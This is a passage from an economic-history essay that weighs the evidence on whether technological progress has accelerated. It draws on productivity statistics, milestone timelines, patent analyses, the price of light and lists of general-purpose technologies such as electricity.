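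American productivity growth has partly recovered. Output per hour in businesses outside farming grew about 2% a year between the end of 2019 and 2025, up from roughly 1.5% over the previous twelve years, according to official figures. In the euro area, output per hour barely rose between 2019 and 2024. In 2016 Gordon forecast that productivity in the whole American economy would grow 1.2% a year up to 2040. That now looks somewhat low, although business productivity usually grows faster than productivity in the economy as a whole. The recent American rate is still well below the 2.8% a year of 1920 to 1970.

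### Growth that the statistics miss

Mokyr doubts that these figures can measure technological progress. He argues that economists designed output statistics for an economy of wheat and steel, where a ton is much the same from one year to the next. The statistics are poor at measuring new goods, better versions of old ones, and free online services. On this view, the slowdown since 1970 may largely reflect what statisticians fail to count.

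Price indexes are part of the problem. When a new product replaces an old one, statisticians have often assumed that a dollar spent on either buys the same amount of service. If the new product does the job at a tenth of the cost, this assumption leaves the gain out of the accounts, as happened repeatedly with lighting. The accounts also omit gains that nobody sells. If people lived twenty years longer and consumed the same amount each year, measured living standards would not rise.

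Gordon agrees that output statistics understate progress, but thinks they missed more before 1970 than after. The earlier omissions include running water, indoor toilets and a fall in infant mortality from 22% in 1890 to under 1% after 1950. Measurement has also improved. The American consumer price index did not cover cars until 1936, and statisticians later adjusted car and computer prices for quality.

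For mismeasurement to account for all of the American slowdown, the missing growth would have to be about 1.1 percentage points a year larger in 1970 to 2006 than in 1920 to 1970, and about 1.9 points larger in the decade after 2006. The statistics now omit the value of free maps and video calls, but they earlier omitted the value of antibiotics and clean water, so the omissions would have to be far larger now. Nordhaus, who has done much of the work on mismeasured prices, also finds that the gains from better health were larger in Gordon's special century than before or after it.

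Unmeasured gains could still change the date of the acceleration. Crafts estimated that including the value of longer lives triples the growth of American income per person in both 1900–1929 and 1929–1950. Growth in the early twentieth century then looks much faster, which supports Gordon's claim that the special century began before 1920. The estimate gives less support to electrification as the cause, because clean water and sewers account for much of the fall in deaths.

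### Which version of the claim survives

In England, growth accelerated before electrification. Productivity was probably growing by the seventeenth century, and output per hour was growing faster in the 1860s than in any earlier period on record.

The productivity records also give little support to the claim that electrification brought the largest acceleration. American growth in output per hour rose by 1.3 percentage points after 1920, nearly doubling. British growth had risen by almost 1.8 points from the period 1800–1830 to the period 1856–1873, starting from a much lower base. The American acceleration looks proportionally larger in total factor productivity, whose growth rate roughly tripled after 1920 in Gordon's accounts. But in Abramovitz and David's figures, that rate had already tripled around 1890, when power stations were less than ten years old.

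In the half-century after 1920, as electricity spread through factories and homes, the United States had the fastest sustained growth recorded in a leading economy. The national totals don't separate electricity's contribution from the effects of cars, roads, chemicals, mass schooling and a world war in the same period.

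## Counts of inventions, patents and the performance of single technologies

Counts of inventions and measurements of single devices come closer to technology itself than national output does.

### Timelines and accelerating returns

Max Roser's timeline in Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023) begins with stone tools 3.4 million years ago and spirals outwards, with each turn covering 200,000 years. People control fire after twelve turns. Roser unrolls the spiral for the last 12,000 years and stretches the scale again from 1800, because on a single scale nearly all the inventions would crowd into one corner. The first powered flight and the first Moon landing were 66 years apart, so many people lived through both.

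The inventor Ray Kurzweil stated this impression as a law in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that each stage of technology supplies the tools for making the next, and that success attracts more resources. He estimated that the rate of progress therefore doubles every ten years. On that assumption, the twenty-first century would see as much progress as about 15,000 years at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil's own figure was 20,000, and he also thought that the doubling time was getting shorter.

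He accepted that any one technology eventually runs out of room. Its performance follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. The simplest such curve is the logistic,

*X* = *M*/(1 + e^(−α(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ the date of the midpoint and α the steepness. Fisher and Severini explain how Kurzweil gets from these curves to endless growth. Each technology builds on the last, so a new S-curve takes over as the old one flattens, and the chain as a whole keeps rising exponentially. His best example is computing, which passed from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. He plotted 49 machines and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by 2001.

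The chart that made the law famous, in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), shows milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. It plots the time from each milestone to the next against the time before the present, with both axes logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line.

At both ends of that line, the gap between one milestone and the next is about half of the time between the first milestone and the chart's present. Life began roughly four billion years ago, and complex cells appeared about two billion years later. The personal computer appeared nearly 30 years before the chart's present, and the World Wide Web followed 14 years later. If every gap is half of the time left, the milestones fall 1,000, 500 and 250 years ago and so on, and pile up without limit at whatever date the author calls "now". Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) pointed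 out that the chart stopped about 30 years short of its own publication. Extended to August 2005, the chart implied a major invention about once a week.

### Lists and memory

Kurzweil defended the line by arguing that it did not depend on his own choice of events, because fifteen different lists showed the same trend. Theodore Modis, the physicist who had collected the lists, disagreed. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he explained that he had found fourteen lists, only twelve of them independent. A Nobel laureate had sent him one without dates, so Modis added the dates himself. Another consisted of Modis's own guesses, and one of the twelve came from a biology professor's class assignment on the internet. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average of thirteen of the others.

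Even fully independent lists could share a bias toward recent events, because people know these in more detail and fewer old ones stand out in a society's memory. After an acquaintance told him that he should have included Facebook, Modis (2012) ended *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* by wondering whether there had been any acceleration at all. He thought this bias alone could produce the exponential pattern.

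The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber also doubted his own list of historical events. *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (Schmidhuber, 2006) arranges history in successively halved intervals that converge around 2040. It places farming 128 lifetimes of 80 years before that date, the Second Industrial Revolution two lifetimes before it, and the first commercial computers one. Schmidhuber allowed each date an error of about 10%, but the entry for eight lifetimes, or about 1400, includes the Mongol Empire and the Reformation, which both fall outside that margin. He told readers to be skeptical of the list because he was born in 1963 and wanted to see the convergence. He suggested that history books may give equal space to ever longer periods further back, which would make a convergence seem near whenever such a list was drawn up.

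If so, people in every period should believe that change has just become unprecedented. *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating*, an article from the American technology think tank ITIF, collects examples of this belief, from Henry Adams in front of a dynamo in 1900 to the futurist Alvin Toffler in 1970.

The memory objection is strong against these charts because it predicts a straight line even if there was no acceleration. It is much weaker against the record of stone tools, which does not depend on what anyone remembers. Lists also differ on basic facts. Roser places writing and the wheel several thousand years apart, while Kurzweil treats them as a single milestone.

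Modis derived a testable forecast from his lists. He grouped 302 events into 28 milestones, assumed that all were equally important, and calculated the change each brought by dividing its importance by the time until the next milestone. An exponential curve fitted to the results predicted further milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and one every six days by 2022. That forecast has plainly failed. A logistic curve put the next milestone in 2033.

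Modis was also too confident in S-curves. When a logistic curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15% higher, so the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off for a time at about a third of the population, but it is now well above half.

### Inventions per person

Another physicist, Jonathan Huebner, used a much longer list to argue that innovation had been slowing since the nineteenth century. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by world population. The rate was highest in the 1840s, and a smooth curve through the yearly figures peaked in 1873. American patents per resident peaked in 1916. Huebner concluded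 that technology had reached about 85% of an economic limit and would reach 95% in 2038.

The limit comes from his choice of a bell curve, adjusted for population growth, because a bell curve has to come down again. He compared it only with exponential growth in innovations per person, so any slower rise or levelling off would have counted as evidence for a limit.

Dividing by population also means that the rate of innovation can fall while the number of innovations rises. In 2024 Huebner's curve fell below the highest rate of the Dark Ages, three important developments a year per billion people. That rate gives 24 developments a year among eight billion people, but fewer than one among the 265 million people alive in the year 1000. The twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, as Huebner noted, but population grew faster.

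Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, read the figures as a fall in the share of the world's people who produce innovations. Much of the population growth was in poor countries, where few people had the schooling or equipment to invent. Huebner had foreseen this objection and so added the American patents, but patent figures now count against his argument. According to Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, patents per head halved between 1915 and 1985 and had recovered to 75% of their peak by 1999. In 2019 the US Patent Office granted about 167,000 patents to American residents, or roughly 500 per million people, compared with fewer than 400 per million at the 1916 peak.

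The recovery shows that the bell curve was wrong, but it is weak evidence of faster invention, because firms also patent more when courts protect patents more strongly or when rivals are stockpiling them.

### Breakthrough patents

Comparing the wording of patents by computer avoids relying on either human memory or raw counts. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021) does this for American patents since 1840. It gives more weight to words that were rare in earlier patents, so "electricity" counted for a lot when it was new and for little once it was common. It then measures how similar each patent is to those filed before and after it. Patents that resemble few earlier patents and many later ones score highly, and the paper calls the highest-scoring ones breakthroughs.

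Breakthroughs came in three waves. Electricity and transport led the first, in the 1880s. Chemicals and electricity led the second, in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications have led the third since the 1980s. These waves are better evidence for the importance of electrification than any timeline, because nobody had to decide in advance that electricity mattered. They also fit the American productivity record, in which the fastest growth overlapped with the second wave.

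The patent texts start too late to include the early steam engine, so there is no earlier wave for comparison, and the waves don't show that electrification began the acceleration. The method can also count a change of vocabulary as a change of technology, and it cannot fully score recent patents until later ones exist.

### How many researchers it takes

Huebner divided inventions by everyone alive. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided progress by the people trying to produce it. Their starting point is

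growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

They estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on research by the wage of highly skilled workers, which also captures equipment and assistants.

Moore's law is their clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, or grew about 35% a year in their accounting. As ITIF quotes them, the number of researchers needed for each doubling rose more than 18-fold. Because the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its starting value, a decline of nearly 7% a year over 43 years.

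"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also reports falling research productivity in crop yields and medicine. For the whole American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, so growth is now a little over half what it was. By the paper's estimate, research effort has to double every 13 years just to keep growth constant. Jones's growth model predicts this pattern when its parameter φ is below 1.

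The finding that research productivity fell depends on counting ideas as percentage improvements. In 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, a more than two million-fold rise, and the number of transistors added per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold. Economists have a good reason to prefer percentages, since living standards grow in percentages. But productivity measured this way can fall while each researcher achieves more in absolute terms.

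Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all American firms over 46 years. Patents per researcher rose, and the link between a firm's patents and its growth stayed fairly stable, but the part of firms' growth unrelated to patenting fell. If they are right, Bloom and colleagues, in their figures for the whole economy, wrongly attribute to research a slowdown that has other causes. The Moore's law calculation would still hold, because it compares the number of researchers directly with improvements in chips.

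### Whether discoveries have become less disruptive

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, looked at how later work cites earlier work. If a discovery makes its predecessors obsolete, later authors should cite it without citing the papers it built on. They scored each paper or patent as

(*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*),

where *a* is the number of later works that cite it alone, *b* the number that cite it together with its references, and *c* the number that cite only its references. The score runs from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite a discovery alone, two cite both and two cite only its references, it scores 0.4.

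Across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, the average disruptiveness score fell by over 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 79% to 92% for patents between 1980 and 2010, depending on the field. The number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant, so the average fell because the number of less disruptive ones grew.

Critics traced much of the decline to gaps in the records. If a database lists no references for a paper, *b* and *c* are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst and colleagues (2024) found that such papers were far more common in the early years, and that most of the decline disappeared without them. The patent data also left out references to patents from before 1976, so a patent from 1980 seemed to have few predecessors.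 In *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023) attributed 88% of the decline in patents' disruptiveness to this cut-off, and found that the number of highly disruptive patents had risen since 1980.

Park and his colleagues replied that a decline remains when they adjust statistically for missing references. Some decline may be real, but these scores are too sensitive to the quality of old records to show that inventors have become more timid. Neither side found that the number of highly disruptive patents had fallen.

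### The price of light

Measurements of performance avoid the problem of deciding what counts as an invention. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), the economist William Nordhaus followed a single service, light, from prehistory to the 1990s by calculating how long a person had to work to get 1,000 lumen-hours, about what a 60-watt incandescent bulb gives in an hour and a quarter. For the early figures, he burned wood, lit an ancient Roman lamp with sesame oil, and measured the light himself.

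| Source of light | Hours of work for 1,000 lumen-hours | Yearly growth in light per hour of work since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Open fire, prehistoric | 58 | |
| Stone Age lamp | 50 | close to zero |
| Babylonian oil lamp, about 1750 BCE | 42 | close to zero |
| Tallow candle, 1800 | 5.4 | 0.06% |
| Electric filament bulb, 1900 | 0.22 | 3.2% |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 0.00012 | 8.5% |

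Progress in lighting clearly accelerated, and the evidence does not depend on which inventions people remember. Progress was already about fifty times faster in the nineteenth century than before, with much of the improvement coming from gas and kerosene lamps, and it became faster again with electric light. Electrification should show its largest gains in lighting, so even this second acceleration is weak evidence about the rest of the economy.

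Better lamps account for only part of the 45,000-fold gain since 1800 in the amount of light that wages can buy. A compact fluorescent bulb gives about 900 times as much light as a tallow candle for the same energy. The remaining factor of 50 came from cheaper energy and higher wages, and wages rose because of progress in many other industries.

### Rates of improvement across technologies

Studies of many technologies suggest that light is unusual. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Singh, Triulzi and Magee started with 30 technologies whose performance other researchers had measured over decades. They found that technologies whose patents were central to the citation network, linking many earlier inventions to many later ones, had improved faster. They used this relation to estimate improvement rates for 1,757 groups of patents, which together contain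 97% of American patents granted between 1976 and 2015.

| Technology | Estimated improvement per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Candles | 2.8% | 25 years |
| Oil and gas drilling | 6.5% | 11 years |
| Electric motors | 8.8% | 8 years |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 5 years |
| Internal combustion engines | 14.0% | 5 years |
| Average of all 1,757 | 19.2% | 3.6 years |
| Integrated circuits | 36.5% | 1.9 years |
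| Network management software | 228.8% | 4 months |

The doubling times assume continuous growth. More than 60% of the groups improve at less than 12.5% a year, and only 201 improve faster than integrated circuits. Computers are therefore an extreme case by which to judge the pace of technology. The fastest figures are also the least certain, because researchers have rarely measured software performance over long periods, and Singh and colleagues had to infer its rate of improvement from other kinds of technology.

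How fast a technology improves doesn't measure its importance either. Electric motors improve at less than half the average rate, but they are on Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's short list of general-purpose technologies. ITIF similarly argues that a computer that is twice as fast is rarely twice as useful.

Each technology improves at a roughly constant rate over time, which is the most important finding for the question of acceleration. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that performance wanders randomly around an exponential trend, and that the S-curves in short stretches of data disappear in longer ones. This supports Kurzweil's chain of S-curves over Modis's view that every trend is approaching a ceiling, but it doesn't support the claim that progress within a technology speeds up. Technology as a whole can still accelerate if new, fast-improving technologies keep joining the old, slow ones,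 much as Hanson's growth modes overtake one another.

Jumps are the exception to these steady trends. The *Discontinuous Progress Investigation* (2020), by the research project AI Impacts, looked for them by calculating how many years of progress at the previous rate each new record represented. It found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, for explosive power per kilogram, and the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858, for the speed of sending a message across the ocean. The researchers looked for likely cases, so jumps must be rarer among technologies in general. A century's worth of progress is also a small step if the earlier trend was almost flat.

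### More invention from many more inventors

A technology can improve by the same percentage every year while research productivity, measured as improvement per researcher, falls because more people are working on it. The evidence on patents, chips and light fits this pattern better than it fits either Kurzweil's explosion or Huebner's decline.

Bloom and colleagues assume that the extra researchers were necessary and that Moore's law would have slowed without them. Singh and colleagues cite work suggesting otherwise, in which improvement stayed exponential even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. In their own estimates, the number of patents in a technology was only weakly related to how fast it improved. These findings do not refute Bloom and colleagues, because patents are a rough measure of effort and a technology can benefit from advances in related ones. If Bloom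 and colleagues are right, technology has kept its pace only because the research workforce kept growing, and progress will slow when that growth ends unless something else, such as AI, takes over part of the research.

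## Which technologies count as general-purpose

A general-purpose technology such as the electric motor can improve slowly and still matter a lot, because so much else depends on it. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, contrasts steam power with a better bread oven, which makes bakers more productive but does little for anyone else. To test whether general-purpose technologies drive growth, researchers first need a way to identify them that does not assume they do.

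### The three original criteria

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg proposed three criteria for a general-purpose technology. Firms in many industries use it, because it performs a function that many products or production methods need. It keeps getting better or cheaper for a long time. Each improvement in the technology also makes its users' own research more productive, and their inventions in turn make further improvements more worthwhile.

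Their example of such a function for steam engines, and later electric motors, is continuous rotary motion. For electronics it is binary logic, the processing of signals that are either on or off. Neither function looked general at first. Sewing and polishing were manual jobs that hardly anyone expected a turning shaft to take over, and few engineers would have described mixing fuel and air in a car engine as computing. Binary circuits can imitate most mechanical devices, but they usually need far more parts. The circuits became general only when mass production made the extra parts cheap enough not to matter. Manufacturers first put transistors in hearing aids, then radios, and later televisions and computers.

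The third criterion distinguishes these technologies from ordinary cost savings. Electricity benefited factories more by letting engineers redesign them around it than by lowering their energy bills.

### Why makers and users both invest too little

The third criterion also creates a problem, because the makers of a general-purpose technology and the firms that use it each gain from research that the other pays for. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, the maker chooses the quality of the technology, and each user chooses how much to improve its own products. Better chips make it more profitable to design better computers, and better computers increase the demand for chips.

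Suppose that an extra dollar of research by either the maker of a technology or its users creates $1.50 of value, which the two sides divide through the technology's price. Each side needs two-thirds of the value its research creates to break even. They cannot both get two-thirds, so at least one side will not spend the dollar, even though the two together would gain from it. If the maker sells at cost, users have the right incentive to do research, but the maker cannot recover its research spending. If the maker could charge every user the full value of the technology, users would have no reason to do research of their own.

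Each new industry that buys chips makes it more worthwhile to improve them, which benefits all the other industries that use them, but no buyer takes this into account. Less research by users also shrinks the market for the technology, so its maker improves it less. This in turn gives users less reason to do research, and some industries never adopt the technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that research by both makers and users will be "too little, too late".

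Binding agreements between makers and users would help, but every firm would rather that others made them. A large customer with unusual needs can also start the process. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Defense Department paid high prices for electronic components more advanced than manufacturers could yet produce, and the telephone company AT&T and the computer maker IBM also drove basic advances. In the nineteenth century, railways and steamships created a similar demand for stronger metals. The model implies that the timing of a general-purpose technology depends partly on who happens to need it early. It also implies that stronger patents for the maker may backfire by giving users less reason to invent.

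Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory is about why growth might be slower than it could be. It covers one technology and its users, and they acknowledge that they extend its conclusions to the whole economy without modelling the economy as a whole. The theory does not establish that a few technologies have driven whole eras of growth.

### Six characteristics

Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, expand the three criteria to six. They drop the requirement of a single underlying function, partly because historians had criticized the example of rotary motion. Early steam engines produced back-and-forth motion, which craftsmen had known for centuries how to turn into rotation.

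| Characteristic | How electricity meets it |
|---|---|
| It develops together with technologies that support it | Generators, transformers and transmission lines |
| It makes many further inventions possible | Washing machines, refrigerators and computers |
| Some of those inventions change society | Electric machine tools helped make the assembly line possible, which led to the family car and the suburb |
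| It has no close substitute | Fast post could partly replace the telephone, but nothing else can run a computer |
| People use it across most of the economy | A city-wide power cut stops almost everything |
| It starts out crude and improves | Two centuries of experiments came before the telegraph, and power for general use came later still |

In this definition, a technology is a body of knowledge, such as how to generate and distribute electricity, rather than a single machine, so it rarely has a definite starting date. Bekar and colleagues think that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but that nobody can say exactly when it became one. They exclude calculus and the principle of the lever because people use these to develop technologies, but they are not technologies themselves. Hydrogen fuel cells do not qualify either,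 because nobody has made them efficient enough for wide use.

The three-masted sailing ship is harder to classify. In the fifteenth century, shipbuilders combined three known kinds of sail with smoother, stronger hulls, which made regular ocean voyages practical. Merchants then developed marine insurance and joint-stock companies to cope with the risks of long-distance trade. Navigators crossing the Atlantic noticed that the angle between their compass needles and true north kept changing. This encouraged the study of magnetism, including William Gilbert's book of 1600, an early step towards electric power.

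A ship has essentially one use, which is to carry things, so it counts as a general-purpose technology only if the definition requires use across most of the economy rather than many different uses. Bekar and colleagues choose this broader definition, which also includes printing, railways, cars and aeroplanes. Mokyr (2006), in a review of their earlier book, objected that a ship or a printing press produces only one kind of output, while electric power is an input to many kinds. He also asked why ball bearings and pulleys do not count if wheels and engines do.

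### Why growth is not part of the definition

The laser meets all six criteria, according to Bekar and colleagues. Astronomers, shops and hospitals use it, and it has made many new things possible. But it caused no upheaval in the economy, because firms could fit it into their existing buildings and ways of working.

The economists Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau would probably leave it out, since they define a general-purpose technology as one important enough to have a "protracted aggregate impact". Bekar and colleagues reject this kind of definition. If a technology counts only when it has a large effect on the economy, then general-purpose technologies drive growth by definition, and nobody can use the category to ask whether such technologies always have large effects, or under what conditions they do.

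Bekar and colleagues also describe simulations by Carlaw and Lipsey in which general-purpose technologies sustain growth without visibly speeding it up. If no new ones arrive, researchers find it harder and harder to improve the old ones, and growth eventually stops. But several are usually in use at once, at different stages of development, so their effects on national output tend to cancel out. A new one may bring a surge, a slowdown (which some earlier models treated as inevitable) or neither.

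This version of the theory is more realistic than one in which each technology starts only after the last one finishes, but it can hardly be tested with data on national output. The result that growth stops without new general-purpose technologies also depends on assuming that research on existing ones runs into diminishing returns.

### The list of 24

The best-known list comes from Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's 2005 book *Economic Transformations*. It has 24 entries, but copies in circulation differ. According to a footnote in the 2022 version of Wikipedia's *General-purpose technology*, the article's table had more than 24 entries, and the source of the extra ones was unclear. Some copies include money and others include nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. The version below, which includes nanotechnology but not money, is probably the original, since Lipsey,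 Carlaw and Bekar later described nanotechnology as an emerging general-purpose technology.

| Date | Technologies |
|---|---|
| 9000 to 8000 BCE | Domestication of plants |
| 8500 to 7500 BCE | Domestication of animals |
| 8000 to 7000 BCE | Smelting of ore |
| 4000 to 3000 BCE | Wheel |
| 3400 to 3200 BCE | Writing |
| 2800 BCE | Bronze |
| 1200 BCE | Iron |
| Early Middle Ages | Water wheel |
| 15th century | Three-masted sailing ship |
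| 16th century | Printing |
| Late 18th century | Steam engine, factory system |
| Mid-19th century | Railways, iron steamship |
| Late 19th century | Internal combustion engine, electricity |
| 20th century | Car, aeroplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology |
| 21st century | Nanotechnology |

Lipsey and his co-authors list 24 general-purpose technologies, starting with farming. They treat speech, clothing, fire, pottery and sharp-edged weapons as older foundations on which the 24 depend. The list includes lean production, a method Japanese carmakers developed for running factories with little stock and waste.

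The next table counts the entries in each period, leaving out nanotechnology because its place on a 2005 list was a forecast. The third column counts related entries as one technology. It merges the steam engine with railways and steamships; the combustion engine with the car and the aeroplane; the domestication of plants with that of animals; the three kinds of metalworking; mass production with lean production; and computers with the internet. The last column instead removes printing and the five kinds of transport from the three-masted ship onwards, because each has only one general use.

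| Period | All entries | Related entries merged | Single-use entries removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9000 BCE to 1400 | 8 (one per 1,300 years) | 5 (one per 2,100 years) | 8 (one per 1,300 years) |
| 1400 to 1750 | 2 (one per 175 years) | 2 (one per 175 years) | 0 |
| 1750 to 1870 | 4 (one per 30 years) | 2 (one per 60 years) | 2 (one per 60 years) |
| 1870 to 2000 | 9 (one per 14 years) | 5 (one per 26 years) | 7 (one per 19 years) |

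In every version of the list, new entries become more frequent over time, and this acceleration starts before electricity. In the full list, the rate of new entries rises about sevenfold after 1400, another sixfold after 1750, and another twofold after 1870. Merging only the engine with the car and the computer with the internet would leave seven entries after 1870, or one every 19 years, which is still faster than before 1870.

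The earliest of these increases depends on counting the ship and the printing press as general-purpose technologies. If single-use technologies like these are excluded, no new general-purpose technology appears between the water wheel and the steam engine, and the acceleration begins in the eighteenth century.

Measured in entries per century, the largest increase is at 1870, from 3.3 to 6.9. But 13 entries are too few to establish that the rate rose. If they had been equally likely to appear in any year between 1750 and 2000, there would be about a one in six chance of nine or more falling after 1870. The rate also hardly changes after electricity arrives, with two entries in the last thirty years of the nineteenth century and seven in the twentieth. If related entries are merged, the twentieth century has only three, which would be a slowdown.

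The pace was also uneven before 1400. Seven of the eight technologies listed for that period had appeared by 1200 BCE, and only the water wheel appeared in the next 2,600 years.

Like the timelines of milestones, this list may favour the recent past. It includes lean production but no reorganisation of ancient workshops, perhaps because none was as important or because nobody recorded it. Merging entries corrects for splitting recent technologies too finely, but it cannot add forgotten ones. The dates also seem to mark wide use more than invention, so the counts partly measure how fast technologies spread. For example, the list places printing in the sixteenth century, although Gutenberg was printing in the 1450s.

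Dividing the technologies by type avoids comparing metals with management methods. Carlaw and Lipsey's *A General Theory of Sustained Growth with CoExisting GPTs* uses classes such as transport equipment, forms of organisation, power sources and information technologies. Among information technologies, almost 5,000 years separate writing from printing, about 400 separate printing from the computer, and only a few decades separate the computer from the internet. Among power sources, the steam engine followed the water wheel by about a thousand years, and electricity and internal combustion followed steam by about a century. The list has no new power source since then, so even on this list, not every kind of technology shows acceleration.

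### Shorter lists and successive revolutions

Some economists accept only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution: steam, electricity and, with less agreement, information technology. These came roughly a century apart, so the short list shows no acceleration. Bekar and colleagues object that such a list makes it hard to see how technologies interact. For example, electricity competed with steam, while biotechnology and robotics both depend on computers and electricity. The short list also leaves out the internal combustion engine, which seems hard to justify under any of the definitions.

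Another tradition groups technologies into revolutions. In 1988 the economists Christopher Freeman and Carlota Perez described "techno-economic paradigms", each a set of key technologies and their supporting structures. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) combines later work by Perez and by Robert Ayres with the 2005 list.

| Period | Main change | General-purpose technologies |
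|---|---|---|
| 1770 to 1800 | From water power to coal | Steam power |
| 1825 to 1850 | Steam in textiles and on railways | Factories, railways |
| 1860 to 1900 | Steel, lighting, telephones and motors | Electricity, internal combustion engine |
| 1930 to 1950 | Synthetic materials and electronics | Mass production |
| From 1980 | Computers joined with telecommunications | Computer, internet |

The revolutions in this scheme start 55, 35, 70 and 50 years apart, or about twice a century, with no tendency to speed up. Electricity belongs to the third of the five. Because the scheme begins in 1770, it cannot show whether the pace was slower before then. It also places the factory system in a later period than the 2005 list does, which shows how loose the dates are.

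Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank the agricultural and industrial revolutions above any of these five. In their view, electricity changed daily life but did not change civilisation as fundamentally as farming did, or raise human well-being as sharply as the Industrial Revolution did. But they count the sustained growth that followed steam and coal as part of the Industrial Revolution, so they have already credited it with much of the growth that electricity might explain.

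DeLong's eras get shorter over time. In *All That Is Solid Melts into Air*, he argues that since 1870 about a fifth of the economy has been transformed every thirty years, with productivity in the leading sectors rising fivefold. In the steam age before that, such a rise took about a century. If a fifth of the economy becomes five times as productive and the rest doesn't change, average productivity rises by 80%, so each era comes close to doubling it. The three centuries before 1770 also brought roughly one doubling in the leading region. Because each era covers about one doubling, eras must get shorter whenever growth speeds up. Their length therefore restates DeLong's growth estimates and is not separate evidence for a break at 1870.

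### Tests with patents

Patent citations offer a way to identify general-purpose technologies without relying on a historian's judgement. If inventors in many fields cite a patent, it should be more general than one that only its own field cites. Researchers often measure this with the index

1 − (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …),

where each *s* is the share of later citations that come from one field. If all the citations come from a single field, the index is 0. If they come equally from five fields, it is 0.8.

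As Bekar and colleagues report, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas found in 2004 that electrical patents were highly original but scored lower on generality than patents in some other fields, especially chemicals. Electrical patents also received fewer citations, and inventors stopped citing them sooner. Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity did not fit the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology.

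Bekar and colleagues reply that citations record legal links between inventions rather than the technical links that make electricity important. The inventor of an electric mixer has no reason to cite the patent on a generator. Inventors may also cite a technology less as it becomes common, because they take it for granted. The new factory layouts that electricity made possible often involved no patent at all. The generality scores also reflect citations made between 1976 and 2002, decades after most American factories had electrified, and the data leave out computers and communications. One of the most general patents in the study, for an electric contact, ranked highly because of a chemical discovery about alloys, although the contact was part of the electrical system.

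These objections are convincing for electricity. The study that compared the wording of patents instead of their citations found that electricity was prominent in two of its three waves of breakthroughs, so the low scores may reflect the limits of citation data more than the technology itself. Other work suggests that the high scores for chemicals partly reflect how patent offices draw their categories. *Assessing the nature of nanotechnology* (Youtie, Iacopetta and Graham, 2007) reports that Bronwyn Hall and Manuel Trajtenberg found in 2004 that some patent classes, particularly chemical ones, are broader than others. Hall and Trajtenberg also found that technologies that look general-purpose by their citations do not always have unusually fast growth in new patents.

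Youtie and colleagues applied the index to nanotechnology, comparing it with information technology, which most economists consider general-purpose, and with drugs, which they do not. Nanotechnology appeared to be general. They caution that such tests need a long history of citations, which a new technology does not have. A broad spread of citations also shows only that inventors find a technology relevant in many fields, not that it will become cheap and efficient enough for most of the economy to use.

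Bekar and colleagues argue that evidence can prove that a technology is general-purpose but can hardly ever disprove it, since later historians might find characteristics that earlier ones missed. They make an exception for simple objects such as felt-tipped pens, whose uses anyone can list. Their argument makes the category too easy to defend. If a historian's list of examples can establish that electricity belongs, a thorough search that finds few examples should count against another candidate, even if it cannot rule it out.

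### Field's objection

The economic historian Alexander Field argued in 2011 that the category of general-purpose technologies may obscure more than it clarifies. The cotton gin had a single purpose but a large effect on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses but had very little effect. Field also doubted that the histories of steam, electricity and computers are similar enough to teach a common lesson. He thought writers looking for one decisive invention got the history wrong. Several had credited the dynamo with making commercial electric power possible, but he considered the steam turbine the critical step.

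Bekar and colleagues answer that the felt-tipped pen has many close substitutes and so fails their fourth criterion. They do not claim that only general-purpose technologies can have large effects, so the cotton gin is not a counterexample. They accept that electricity had no single decisive invention, and treat the turbine as a separate technology that electricity needed. To explain how one category can include technologies as different as steam, electricity and computers, they compare it to "monopoly" or "oligopoly", terms that economists find useful even though firms within each group differ and the boundaries are blurred.

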